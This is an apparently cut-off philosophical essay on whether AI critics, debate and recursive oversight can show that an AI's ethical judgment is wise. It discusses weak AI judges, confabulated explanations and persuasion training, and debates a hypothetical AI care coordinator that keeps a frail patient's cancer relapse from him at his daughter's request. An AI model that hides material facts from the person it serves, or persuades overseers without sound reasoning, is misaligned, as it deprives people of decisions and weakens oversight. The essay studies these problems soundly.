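# Can AI critics, debate and recursive oversight tell us whether an AI's ethical judgment is wise?

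## The problem of recognizing wise judgment, and how it arises for AI

Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to judge well what to do where no rule settles it. People who doubt that they have it often look for advice from someone who does, but whoever needs the advice seems badly placed to tell a wise adviser from a plausible one. This old difficulty in philosophy now arises in the oversight of AI. AI systems give ethical advice and make small ethical decisions in the course of other work. Developers and users have to decide whether those judgments are good, and many of them doubt their own judgment. One proposal is to give them AI help, using a system that criticizes the first one, a pair of systems that argue against each other, or a chain of systems in which each helps to oversee the next. Such help might remove the difficulty, or it might leave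 people with the same difficulty about the helpers, whose moral judgment somebody would then have to trust.

### The doctor and the pretender

The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *Charmides* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1927), a dialogue about temperance. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what is and is not knowledge. Socrates asks what someone with only this knowledge could do, and whether, for instance, he could pick out a real doctor.

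Socrates argues that he could not. A branch of knowledge is the particular branch it is because of its subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor must therefore look at what he says and does about health and disease, and ask whether the statements are true and the treatment right. Nobody can pursue either question without medical knowledge. Only a doctor can test a doctor, then, and Critias's temperate man cannot tell the doctor who knows his business from one who merely "pretends or thinks he does". (The second half of that phrase matters: the false doctor may be perfectly sincere.)

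Socrates is refuting a definition here, and the passage does not prove that patients are helpless. A person with no medical knowledge can still count how many of a doctor's patients recover. The count is crude evidence, since a good doctor who takes on hopeless cases will look bad by it. But it is an independent check, meaning evidence about a judge's reliability that does not rest on the same kind of judgment.

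Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* ties practical wisdom to character, which makes wisdom harder to test for. On his account, virtuous action hits a mean between excess and deficiency, and the mean lies where a person of practical wisdom would put it. At the start of Book VI, Aristotle admits that the instruction to follow "the right rule" is true but not at all clear, like telling a sick man to take whatever the medical art prescribes. To learn what the rule requires in a given case, one has to find a wise person and see what that person would choose.

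Recognizing a practically wise person already takes some virtue. Reasoning about action starts from a view of what is best, and Aristotle holds that what is best "is not evident except to the good man", because wickedness deceives people about their starting points. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. A patient usually knows he is not a doctor, but someone who reasons from a false view of what is best may not realize that he lacks wisdom, so an observer can learn very little from his confidence.

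### Why moral expertise is harder to check than other kinds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites the doctor passage and asks a modern version of its question. When two experts contradict each other, can a novice, while remaining a novice, have good reason to believe one over the other? A scientist can use her own views of the subject to evaluate a colleague, but a novice has no views in the field or doesn't trust the ones he has. Someone who doubts his own moral judgment is in the same position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by people who know the field (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

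Goldman is cautiously hopeful about the list but careful about its first item. Many claims in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning that they belong to the field and a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a fallible sign of superior knowledge. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

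Most of this evidence is weaker when the subject is morality, and track records weaken the most. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we have no comparable check for moral expertise. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes her as saying that experts are easiest to identify with "some kind of independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Credentials are not much better as evidence. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reports McGrath's other reason for doubt, that philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without converging on answers. He notes that the people whom different traditions revere as wise also disagree.

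McGrath's claim is about whether we can recognize moral experts. She allows that some people may answer moral questions much better than others, and even that such an expert might not be in a position to know they are one. Showing that experts exist therefore does little to answer her. *An empirical perspective on moral expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise. This is some evidence of a settled professional opinion, though philosophers have a stake in the question, and it does not help an outsider decide which philosopher to believe.

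Evidence of bias is a better independent check on moral judgment. Sherman recounts that the philosopher Nathan King pressed McGrath on slavery, and that in 2011 she granted that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. As Sherman points out, this reason does not depend on a prior answer about slavery, since financial interests also distort judgment on other subjects, where the distortion is easier to see. So some independent checks exist, and other philosophers have proposed more. McGrath replied by asking for a present-day controversy in which one side so clearly depends on bias, bad argument or false information. That is a fair challenge, and it is hardest to meet in the cases where people most want advice.

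In 2007, Michael Cholbi named the moral version of this difficulty the credentials problem. Moral experts have no need to seek out anyone else's moral expertise, while non-experts do not know enough to tell whether advice about a complex situation is correct. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi explains why comparing ethics with science does not solve the problem. Physicists disagree about fundamental theory and remain experts, and one plausible explanation is that their rival theories fit the same observations. In ethics, judgments about particular cases serve as the observations. But those judgments are themselves in dispute in the situations where people seek out an expert, and people go to the expert partly to find out which judgments they should make.

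The credentials problem is limited to contested ethical cases, where informed, careful people disagree and there is no accepted answer to check against. Cholbi thinks that much moral knowledge is widely shared, and that few people are unaware of the presumptions against deceiving or harming others and in favor of keeping promises. Almost anyone could recognize that an adviser who recommended cruelty for fun had bad judgment.

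Careful reflection about whom to trust may improve a person's judgment a great deal, but it cannot by itself show that her capacity to reflect is reliable. Linda Zagzebski argues that someone may rightly treat another person's word as authoritative if she conscientiously judges that the resulting beliefs will survive her own reflection better than beliefs she worked out alone. Lackey objects that a member of a white supremacist group can easily meet this condition, because the group supplied the beliefs with which she reflects. The more closed the community, the more of its doctrine survives. Lackey's objection seems right, and it applies to everyone, because everyone's moral outlook has a history.

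*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, another 2011 paper by McGrath, describes a further oddity with a pair of examples. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and nobody minds. John believes that eating meat is permissible solely because someone he regards as a moral expert told him so, and that seems suspicious. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, as moral realists think, the two cases ought to look alike. Philosophers disagree about why they don't. So even when an adviser is reliable, people want to see what the adviser took to matter as well as the verdict, and a test of wisdom has to cover both.

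### How the problem reaches AI

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each token on the text it was given and the text it has produced so far. Developers train it on very large amounts of human writing, then usually train it further to favor answers that raters prefer.

An AI judge is a language model that takes a question, another model's answer and some criteria, and outputs a score or a preference. Developers use AI judges to compare and train models because human raters are slow and expensive.

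Developers can easily produce an AI that seems wise but isn't, without intending to. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues observe that training typically rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, and that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The result could be a system that often makes the same decisions as a wise person without being wise. Its earlier successes would give no warning that it would decide differently from a wise person in some unfamiliar case. A judge also cannot simply rely on the model's stated reasoning. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models confabulate, giving explanations that do not reflect the process that produced their answers. A language model also gets from its training text what Goldman's smooth talkers had to learn from a coach, so it can supply the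 phrases of humility and balance on demand.

Unlike Aristotle, the article treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, especially the strategies people use to manage their own thinking: knowing the limits of what they know, seeking other perspectives, and balancing different people's interests. Wisdom in this sense is easier to measure than a virtuous character. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from psychological tests that present a social dilemma, ask for reflections on what to do next, and score those reflections against criteria set in advance. Human experts could score them, or other models could, provided their scores converge.

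It is a sensible place to start, but it needs raters who can tell real humility from feigned humility. Agreement between raters does not show that they can, because raters who apply the criteria in the same way may be making the same mistake. The article comes close to conceding this when it lists among its open questions how humans would know if AI wisdom came to exceed their own. It concludes that no advance test can replace experience in the world, so society should introduce such systems slowly.

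### A case without an answer key

Suppose a family relies on an AI care coordinator, which books appointments, passes messages between the clinic and the household, and answers questions about treatment. The father is frail but can understand his situation and make his own decisions. His cancer has returned. His daughter learns of it first and asks the coordinator not to tell him. He has not asked about it, and the coordinator complies. A reviewer at the clinic has to decide whether the coordinator judged well.

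The reviewer can look up the medical facts and read the messages, but neither settles the matter. On one side, the illness and the remaining time are his. He may have treatment to accept or refuse, money to sort out, and people to see. Keeping the news from him because a relative asked treats a competent man as though he were not competent. On the other side, he has been ill before, knows how to ask, and has not asked. Some people do not want to know, and the daughter may understand this about her father better than any clinic does. In some families and cultures, part of being a good child is bearing such news for an elderly parent.

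Familiar rules don't settle what the coordinator should do. "Do not lie" does not obviously apply, because the coordinator has told him nothing false, and whether its silence deceives him depends on what he reasonably expects it to tell him. "Follow the patient's wishes" helps only if somebody knows them. Asking him how much he generally wants to know about his health could reveal his wishes, but an unprompted question may also give the news away, so deciding whether to ask takes judgment too.

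Waiting to see how things turn out does not give the reviewer a correct answer to check against either. Suppose he dies seven months later, after a calm and cheerful summer. Someone who approved of the silence will point to the summer, while someone who disapproved will say that he would have spent it differently had he known, and that a pleasant time does not excuse taking the choice away from him. They still disagree about whether the silence was right, even though they agree about everything that happened. This is a small, domestic example of Cholbi's point about contested observations. A poll of doctors or families would provide evidence of what they accept, but the reviewer would still have to decide how far that bears on this man.

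### The recognition circle

The reviewer faces an instance of the recognition circle, the problem that telling wise judgment from unwise seems to require the wisdom one is looking for. The argument runs as follows.

1. To know whether a verdict in a contested ethical case is wise, a judge must be able to tell sound moral reasoning about the case from flawed reasoning that looks sound.
2. No independent check will do this for her, so she must rely on moral judgment about what matters in the case.
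3. She must find the flaws unaided.
4. Finding them unaided takes practical wisdom.
5. She has no good reason to believe that she has enough practical wisdom for the task.
6. Therefore she cannot know whether the verdict is wise.

McGrath's argument supports premise 2, and attempts to supply an independent check challenge it. Premise 5 is a matter of degree because, as Goldman remarks, both expertise and novicehood come in degrees. A reviewer who cannot resolve the father's case may still see that "she pays the bills" would be a poor reason for silence. The argument is therefore weaker against a judge with partial wisdom than against one with none.

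AI help is meant to defeat premise 3, in the hope that recognizing a flaw that somebody has pointed out takes less wisdom than finding it. Everyday experience gives this hope some support. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar 2021) describes how people prepare for an important moral decision by gathering facts, thinking through analogous cases, checking themselves for bias and talking to people whose judgment they respect. Afterwards they can often see that their first reaction was partial or missed an important consideration. A reviewer who approved of the coordinator's silence might read "he has a brother he has not spoken to in years" and realize at once what she had left out.

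People who have been talked into a bad view by a clever speaker also feel that they now see what they missed. Lohmar's partial answer to the charge of overconfidence is that people can often name the specific improvement and need not rely on a general feeling of having become wiser. This works well for an overlooked brother, since anyone can confirm that he exists. It works less well for the complaint that the reviewer gave too much weight to the father's not asking, because confirming that takes more judgment about weight.

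### What AI help could change

In the father's case, the coordinator is the overseen model, the AI system whose ethical judgment is being assessed. An assistant is an AI system that helps assess it, as a critic, debater or judge. The final judge is the person or AI whose verdict ends the procedure, and the procedure does not check that judge. Here the final judge is the reviewer, though it could be another model.

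An AI critic reads the overseen model's answer and writes objections to it, for example that it ignores a fact or leaves out someone's interests. The final judge considers the answer and the objections together and decides which objections are good.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge still has to decide which side's arguments are better, though she does not have to think of them herself.

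In recursive oversight, people use AI systems they already trust to help oversee the next, more capable ones, then repeat the process. They may be able to examine the first system closely, but their confidence in each later system depends on whether the earlier oversight was sound.

All of these replace premise 3 with a weaker premise, and the outcome depends on what that premise still requires. A judge escapes the circle if the procedure gives her good reason to accept or reject the verdict without unchecked moral judgment from any human or machine. The procedure narrows the circle if it still requires such judgment, but less of it. It relocates the circle if it requires as much unchecked judgment as before, but in a different place.

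Relocating a judgment is easy to mistake for narrowing it, because both make the final judge's work easier. Suppose a critic reports that the coordinator never considered whether the father might want to refuse further treatment. The reviewer can confirm the omission from the messages, and if she already accepts that a competent man's say over his treatment matters, she has less left to judge. Now suppose the critic reports that the coordinator gave the daughter's wishes too much weight, and the reviewer, unsure of her own view, adopts the criticism because the critic is usually impressive. Her work has become easier by about the same amount, but the critic has decided how much a daughter's wishes should count, and nobody has tested that judgment.

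## When a check that relies on unproven judgment still tells us something

A check can be informative even if it relies on a critic's untested moral judgment. People check their eyesight by looking at things and check a sum by adding it up again, so rejecting every check that relies on an unproven ability would rule out much more than AI oversight. Some of these checks do provide no information, but we can explain what makes the difference.

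### Checking a source of belief with itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls an attempt to show that a source of belief is reliable epistemically circular if it uses premises that come from the same source. In his main example, someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston looks and sees it. He imagines checking a large sample of reports this way, finding 97% of them correct, and concluding that sense perception is reliable. But he has used his eyes to confirm every report. A camera would not help, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

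The argument isn't circular in the usual way, because "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston thinks it can even succeed. If a person is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her because it looks that way and she has no reason to think otherwise, she can accept each entry in the track record without first establishing that her eyes are reliable. Together, the entries can then justify the conclusion. The argument still can't persuade someone who doubts perception, because he will doubt every entry too. It also can't give her what Alston calls "full reflective assurance". If she tries to defend every premise she uses, she soon has to cite the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes her reasoning circular in the usual, useless way.

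Alston later pointed out, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Epistemic Circularity*, that a crystal-ball gazer can offer the same defense. If gazing is reliable, then a record of gazing, confirmed by more gazing, will show that it is. So knowing that a source can support itself this way doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

Moral judgment, like perception, seems to be something we can check only by using it. Anyone who scores an adviser's past verdicts on contested cases has to use moral judgment. A friend who does the scoring also relies on moral judgment, just as a friend who looks out of the window to check what you saw also relies on perception.

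Banning circularity altogether would lead to skepticism about everything. If we can't trust a source until we've shown it is reliable, we need a second source to show that, and a third to show that the second is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people have only so many sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used. It is therefore more useful to ask which circular checks to tolerate.

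### Circularity and doubt

In 2004 the philosopher Michael Bergmann proposed that whether someone can use a source of belief to learn that it is reliable depends on whether she already doubts it. Someone with no doubts about her color vision may come to know that it is reliable partly by using it, and this circularity is harmless. But if she suspects her color vision, or considers the matter and suspends judgment, she loses her justification for her beliefs about colors and cannot get it back by relying on more beliefs about colors.

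The clinic's reviewer fails this standard because she already doubts her own practical wisdom. A more complacent reviewer may do no better. Reed (2006), in *Epistemic circularity squared?*, objected that doubts a person should have also undermine Bergmann's view. That seems right for AI. A developer who knows that training rewarded a model for pleasing raters has reason to doubt the model's moral judgment, even if he doesn't doubt it.

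### The driver and her fuel gauge

Some circular checks are bad even when nobody doubts anything, so doubt cannot be the whole explanation. Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it accurate or inaccurate. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes from this that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same the next day, when it reads a quarter full. After many days she has a perfect record of matches and infers that the gauge is reliable.

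Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and the gauge happens to be reliable too, so reliabilism counts each of her steps as justified. But she never checked the gauge with a dipstick, though she could have, and she has plainly learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers a diagnosis that does not depend on rejecting reliabilism in particular. He calls Roxanne's procedure a no-lose investigation, and he defines the term by three conditions:

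1. Before she starts, she has no justification for the claim under investigation.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in denying the claim.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few odd cases involving things like memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows an inquiry to support a claim that it could not have counted against. Roxanne's check fails this test because she knew before she first looked that she would record a match whatever the needle showed.

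His second example is closer to AI oversight. A king wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is a ladies' man and convincing inventions if he isn't. The jester obeys, and the stories happen to be true. The king still has no more reason to believe that the jester is a ladies' man than he had before, because his order meant he would hear the same sort of stories either way. Asking a language model for the best possible justification of a verdict it has already given has a similar problem, because a capable model will produce a good-sounding justification whether or not the verdict was wise.

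The no-bad-news test also helps explain why some circular checks seem respectable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable because he says so, but benign to judge his reliability by critically examining a rich body of his testimony. Long testimony can contradict itself or fit badly with what the listener already knows, so it could show that the witness is unreliable even though the listener is still relying on his words.

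### Measuring how much an approval is worth

A check can pass the no-bad-news test and still be useless. A judge that flips a coin rejects half of what it sees, so bad news is always possible, but its rejections have nothing to do with wisdom. A useful judge has to approve of wise verdicts more often than unwise ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

P(approval given wise judgment) / P(approval given unwise judgment)

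Multiplying the odds that a verdict is wise before the judge looks at it by the ratio gives the odds after the judge approves it. If the chance is 50% beforehand, the odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Roxanne's ratio was 1 because she was certain to record a match whether or not the gauge worked.

Suppose two AI judges each examine 100 wise verdicts and 100 unwise ones. The lenient judge approves 95 of the wise verdicts and 90 of the unwise ones, so its approval raises the chance that a verdict is wise from 50% to about 51% (95 of 185 approvals). The stricter judge approves 90 of the wise verdicts and 30 of the unwise ones, so its approval raises the chance to 75% (90 of 120).

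| | Approves, of 100 wise verdicts | Approves, of 100 unwise verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Chance of wisdom after approval | Chance of wisdom after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 95 | 90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Stricter judge | 90 | 30 | 3 | 75% | 13% |

The lenient judge recognizes more of the wise verdicts, so it would look like the better judge in a report that gave only this figure. But almost all of the difference between the judges comes from the unwise verdicts. The last column shows that the lenient judge rejects 10 unwise verdicts for every 5 wise ones, so its rare rejections deserve some attention, even though its approvals deserve very little.

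The starting odds matter as well. If only 20% of the verdicts are wise to begin with, an approval from the stricter judge raises the chance to about 43%, so the verdict is still more likely unwise than wise. (Consulting more judges helps only so far as their mistakes are separate.)

If a judge approves 90% of wise judgments and 30% of unwise ones, its approval is evidence of wisdom even if no one has certified the judge, just as good eyesight gives good evidence to people who have never had their eyes tested. But the reviewer needs some reason to think the rates are 90% and 30% rather than 95% and 90%, which would make approval only weak evidence.

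### Why the rates are so hard to find in ethics

To estimate the two rates, someone has to sort verdicts into wise and unwise ones, then count how many of each the judge approves. Later tests or an autopsy can often show whether a medical diagnosis was correct. But sorting verdicts on contested ethical cases requires moral judgments about those same cases, so McGrath's doubt about identifying moral experts also applies to identifying good AI judges.

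Errors in sorting verdicts into wise and unwise can make a poor judge look excellent. Suppose there are 100 wise verdicts and 100 unwise ones. Of the unwise verdicts, 60 have a subtle flaw that both the reviewer and the AI judge miss, and 40 have an obvious flaw. The judge approves 90 of the wise verdicts, all 60 of the subtly flawed ones and 4 of the 40 obviously flawed ones. Its approval therefore raises the chance that a verdict is wise from 50% to about 58%. But the reviewer sorts the 60 subtly flawed verdicts as wise, so she counts 150 approvals among 160 "wise" verdicts and 4 among 40 "unwise" ones. Although her counting and arithmetic are correct, she concludes that an approval raises the chance from 50% to about 90%.

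She could try to avoid the problem by using only easy cases, where almost everybody agrees on the answer. Cholbi points out that much moral knowledge is widely shared, so there are plenty of these cases. A judge that fails on easy cases is probably unfit for hard ones. Success is less informative, because what matters most is how often the judge approves unwise verdicts, and this surely depends on how well the flaw is hidden. For example, a judge might approve 2% of verdicts that recommend obvious cruelty and 85% of verdicts that weigh a father's silence badly.

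The judge's overall approval rate is useful even if nobody has sorted the verdicts into wise and unwise. Suppose half of the verdicts are wise and the judge approves 92.5% of everything it sees, as the lenient judge does. Even if it approved every wise verdict, these would make up only 50 of every 92.5 approvals, so an approval could not raise the chance that a verdict is wise above 54%. The reviewer can work this out by guessing the share of wise verdicts, without a moral opinion about any particular case. The method can expose a lenient judge but cannot identify a good one, because a coin flip would approve half of the verdicts, just as a perfect judge would.

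So for any AI critic, debate or chain of overseers, we can ask whether it could have rejected the verdict, how much more likely it was to reject an unwise verdict than a wise one, and whose moral judgment that estimate relies on.

### Sliwa's defense of relying on others

Some philosophers think the demand for an independent check is a mistake. Sliwa (2012) argues this most directly in *In defense of moral testimony*. If I may not rely on a friend's moral judgment because I cannot check it independently, then I may not rely on my own, which I cannot check independently either. The demand would also rule out beliefs that nobody worries about, since I can only assess other people's eyesight with my own senses, and their mathematics with my own mathematical reasoning or that of someone else I trust.

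On Sliwa's view, a person needs reason to believe that the adviser is reliable on the question at hand, and such reasons are common. The adviser may be less biased. For example, a couple wondering whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding has an interest in the answer, while a friend does not. The adviser may have more experience. Sliwa compares recognizing unfairness to reading an X-ray, which people learn by seeing many examples. The person may also have seen the adviser judge well before, or received reasonable answers to related questions. Sliwa adds that nobody tests a doctor by asking controversial medical questions, such as how to cure cancer.

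This is a good reply to someone who trusts his own moral judgment but demands proof of other people's. It helps the reviewer less, because she doubts both her own judgment and the adviser's, and showing that they are equally unproven gives her no reason to trust either. Sliwa does consider people with very poor moral judgment, and compares them to someone with severe color blindness, who can safely rely on others because almost anyone sees colors better. The comparison holds where most people are right, as they are about whether to ruin a suit to save a drowning child.

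Sliwa does not extend the defense to controversial questions. Someone who accepts a generally reliable friend's answer about whether eating meat is wrong could easily have asked an equally reliable friend who believes the opposite. Sliwa compares this person to the owner of a supposed Monet whose authenticity divides the experts. The owner cannot settle the matter by picking one expert. The father's case is controversial in the same way, so by Sliwa's account a single adviser's word does not settle it, and this seems to hold for an AI adviser too.

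### Convincing explanations

Julia Driver suggests that people recognize a moral expert much as they recognize an art expert, by how convincing they find the explanation of a judgment. A good critic can point to something in a painting that the viewer had overlooked, and the viewer then sees it without having to take the critic's word for it.

An explanation can convince without being sound. *Moral Expertise* (Driver, 2013) distinguishes several ways of being a moral expert and notes that expertise in action does not imply expertise in judgment or analysis. Skill at explaining may well not imply good judgment either. We have a particular reason to expect this in language models, because their training rewards answers that raters find convincing. Suppose that before this training a reader finds 60% of a model's sound explanations convincing and 20% of its unsound ones, a ratio of 3. If training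 raises these figures to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. These invented numbers show how a model could become more persuasive while its persuasiveness became weaker evidence that its explanations are sound.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with some general principles and some judgments about particular cases, looks for conflicts between them, and revises whichever seems less secure until they are all consistent. The reviewer might start with the principle that competent adults should know the facts about their own health, notice that it rules out a silence she finds kind, and weaken the principle to cover only people who would want to know. Or she might keep the principle and decide that the silence was wrong even though it seemed kind. Any principle or judgment can be revised, which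 makes the method much more self-critical than Roxanne's.

But a person can also reach coherence from bad starting points. Suppose one person begins by thinking that families should carry bad news for their elders, and another by thinking that patients should decide for themselves. Both may revise carefully and end up with consistent views that disagree about the father. Surviving that process does little to show which view is right. Lackey's white supremacist could also reach a stable position, and Roxanne's beliefs fit together perfectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve makes the related point that if knowledge arises from the coherence of a whole set of beliefs, a person can still acquire it by exactly the same circular steps, and just as easily.

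Conflicts between a person's beliefs are better evidence than agreement between them. Suppose the reviewer approves of the silence when a devoted daughter asks for it, but finds that she would condemn it if the request came from a son who stood to inherit. She may be able to name a relevant difference, such as the son's motive. If she cannot, at least one of her judgments is wrong, although she cannot learn which from this method.

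## AI critics: what criticism can test in a moral judgment

An AI critic can search a moral argument for conflicts and other flaws that people miss. Some of its objections are much easier for a person to confirm than others.

### The procedure, applied to the father's case

The critic objects to the overseen model's verdict and reasons. For each objection, the final judge has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether it is serious enough to change her view of the verdict.

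Suppose the clinic's reviewer asks the care coordinator why it kept the news of the father's cancer from him. The coordinator answers that he has not asked, that his daughter knows him well, that he has no treatment decision to make before the autumn, and that the news would spoil his summer. It adds that he remains in charge of his own care. The critic returns four objections:

1. The clinic's last message asks whether he wants more chemotherapy and gives him three weeks to answer.
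2. The coordinator says that he is in charge of his own care, but he can't be in charge of treating an illness he doesn't know he has.
3. He also has a son, who has not heard the news either and is about to take a job abroad.
4. The coordinator gave too much weight to the daughter's opinion and too little to the father's claim to know about his own body.

| Kind of flaw | What the reviewer can confirm | What she still has to judge |
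|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The message exists and sets a deadline | Whether the verdict depended on the mistake |
| Contradiction | The coordinator said one thing and did another | Whether some sensible exception reconciles them |
| Overlooked interest | The son exists and the coordinator never mentioned him | How much his interest counts |
| Wrong weighting | The coordinator did rely heavily on the daughter | Whether it relied on her too heavily |

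The factual error is serious because the coordinator relied on it, giving the absence of a treatment decision as a reason for silence. There is a treatment decision, so that reason fails, and the reviewer can see this whatever she thinks about silence in general.

The contradiction takes a little more judgment to confirm, because the coordinator might reply that a man in charge of his own care is free not to ask. Nearly everyone would agree that the son has some interest in learning that his father is seriously ill. The reviewer can therefore confirm that the coordinator left something out, but not that the omission should change the verdict.

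The objection about weight only offers a different view of the case. A reviewer who could confirm it herself would have had little need for the critic. The critic can sometimes support it by asking whether the reviewer would accept the same silence if a relative who stood to inherit had requested it. This turns the objection into a claim about a possible inconsistency, but the reviewer still has to use moral judgment to decide whether the difference between the two relatives matters.

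A critic can also usefully point out missing information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists noticing such gaps as one of five parts of moral competence. The other four are spotting the relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them to reasons and reaching a coherent judgment. If the critic points out that nobody has looked for a record of how much the father wanted to know during his first illness, the reviewer can search for one.

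### Critics for summaries and computer code

Researchers first tested AI critics on tasks where people could agree about what counts as a flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to summarize passages and to criticize summaries, including its own. Paid reviewers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who saw none.

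That figure might include bad objections that the reviewers accepted, as Saunders and colleagues pointed out, because a count of flaws does not distinguish a valid criticism of a poor summary from a misleading criticism of a good one. So the researchers asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary and record what it was. Reviewers with the critic's help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without it. The writers also checked the reviewers' other objections and judged about the same share valid with help (71%) as without (73%). This is good evidence that the critic helped people see real flaws, at least in summaries.

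In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described constitutional AI, which uses criticism for training. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ratings of which answer is less harmful. People still write the principles, but the model decides how they apply to a particular answer, and Aristotle thought that applying general rules to particular cases took practical wisdom.

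OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, who spent around fifty minutes on each example. It also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints than they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone.

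McAleese and colleagues found that when a critique of code contained more objections, it was more likely to include a real bug but also more likely to include a spurious one. This trade-off probably applies to any critic. Programmers can usually tell the real bugs from the spurious ones by running the code. A reviewer with a long list of moral objections has no comparable test for those about how much weight a consideration deserves.

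Raters also agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. OpenAI then tried the critic on ordinary ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, raters who read its criticism lowered their rating substantially in 24% of cases, while second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings in only 6%. No one had planted flaws in these answers, so persuasion could explain some of the difference.

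Researchers could plant most kinds of flaw in an ethical analysis in the same way. They could take a careful analysis of the father's case and insert a false date, add a sentence that contradicts an earlier one, or delete every mention of the son. Because they would know what the flaws were, they could measure fairly well how often a critic finds factual errors, contradictions and omissions. But they couldn't plant a wrong weighting in a contested case without first knowing the right one, so they would have to guess how well the critic judges weightings.

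*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies of AI-assisted oversight check whether the judge reaches the correct decision, and few check whether she finds the actual mistake. Its dataset contains solutions with expert-marked errors in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban, but not in ethics. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that reasonable disagreement about morality rules out a definitive answer key, and that evaluators should assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

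### Questioning a model about its own argument

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, carried out a test of this kind on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. They gave no marks for the verdict. They measured how well each of nine models could defend whatever verdict it reached, in four steps:

1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers collect the reasoning it produced beforehand and the justification it presented to the reader, and they treat these as two separate texts.
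2. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides which type of argument each text mainly uses, such as an argument from consequences, from analogy or from an established rule. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors catalogued these types, each with "critical questions" that expose its usual weaknesses. The judge rewords the questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers one by one and then as a whole. They consider whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they support it well enough.

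If the coordinator defended its silence as a way of protecting the father's peace of mind, for instance, a critical question might be whether a gentler way of telling him would protect it just as well. The method's most attractive feature is that the critic needs no opinion about whether silence was right, because the question comes from the form of the coordinator's argument. A utilitarian and a strict believer in duty could both score well on it.

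Each scored "cell" is one judge's assessment of one model's defense of one text. The 200 dilemmas, nine models, two texts and two judges would have produced 7,200 cells, but 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted, and 22 more because of refusals and technical errors. That left 6,778. A cell counted as a failure if the judge gave the lowest possible score on any criterion.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defense had failed, and a person settled the 352 disagreements. Failures were uncommon, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of the defenses at random would agree about 70% of the time. People reviewed only the disagreements, so no one checked for mistakes that both judges made, for example because they shared a blind spot.

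Overall, 18.2% of the cells were failures, and two models accounted for about two thirds of those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. The judges also disagreed most about these two models, with conflicting decisions on about 30% of their defenses. Llama's result is partly due to a technical fault, because it often did not follow the required answer format. The software then could not separate its reasoning from its answer, so the judges were partly scoring a mix of the two.

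### Hedging, and who did the judging

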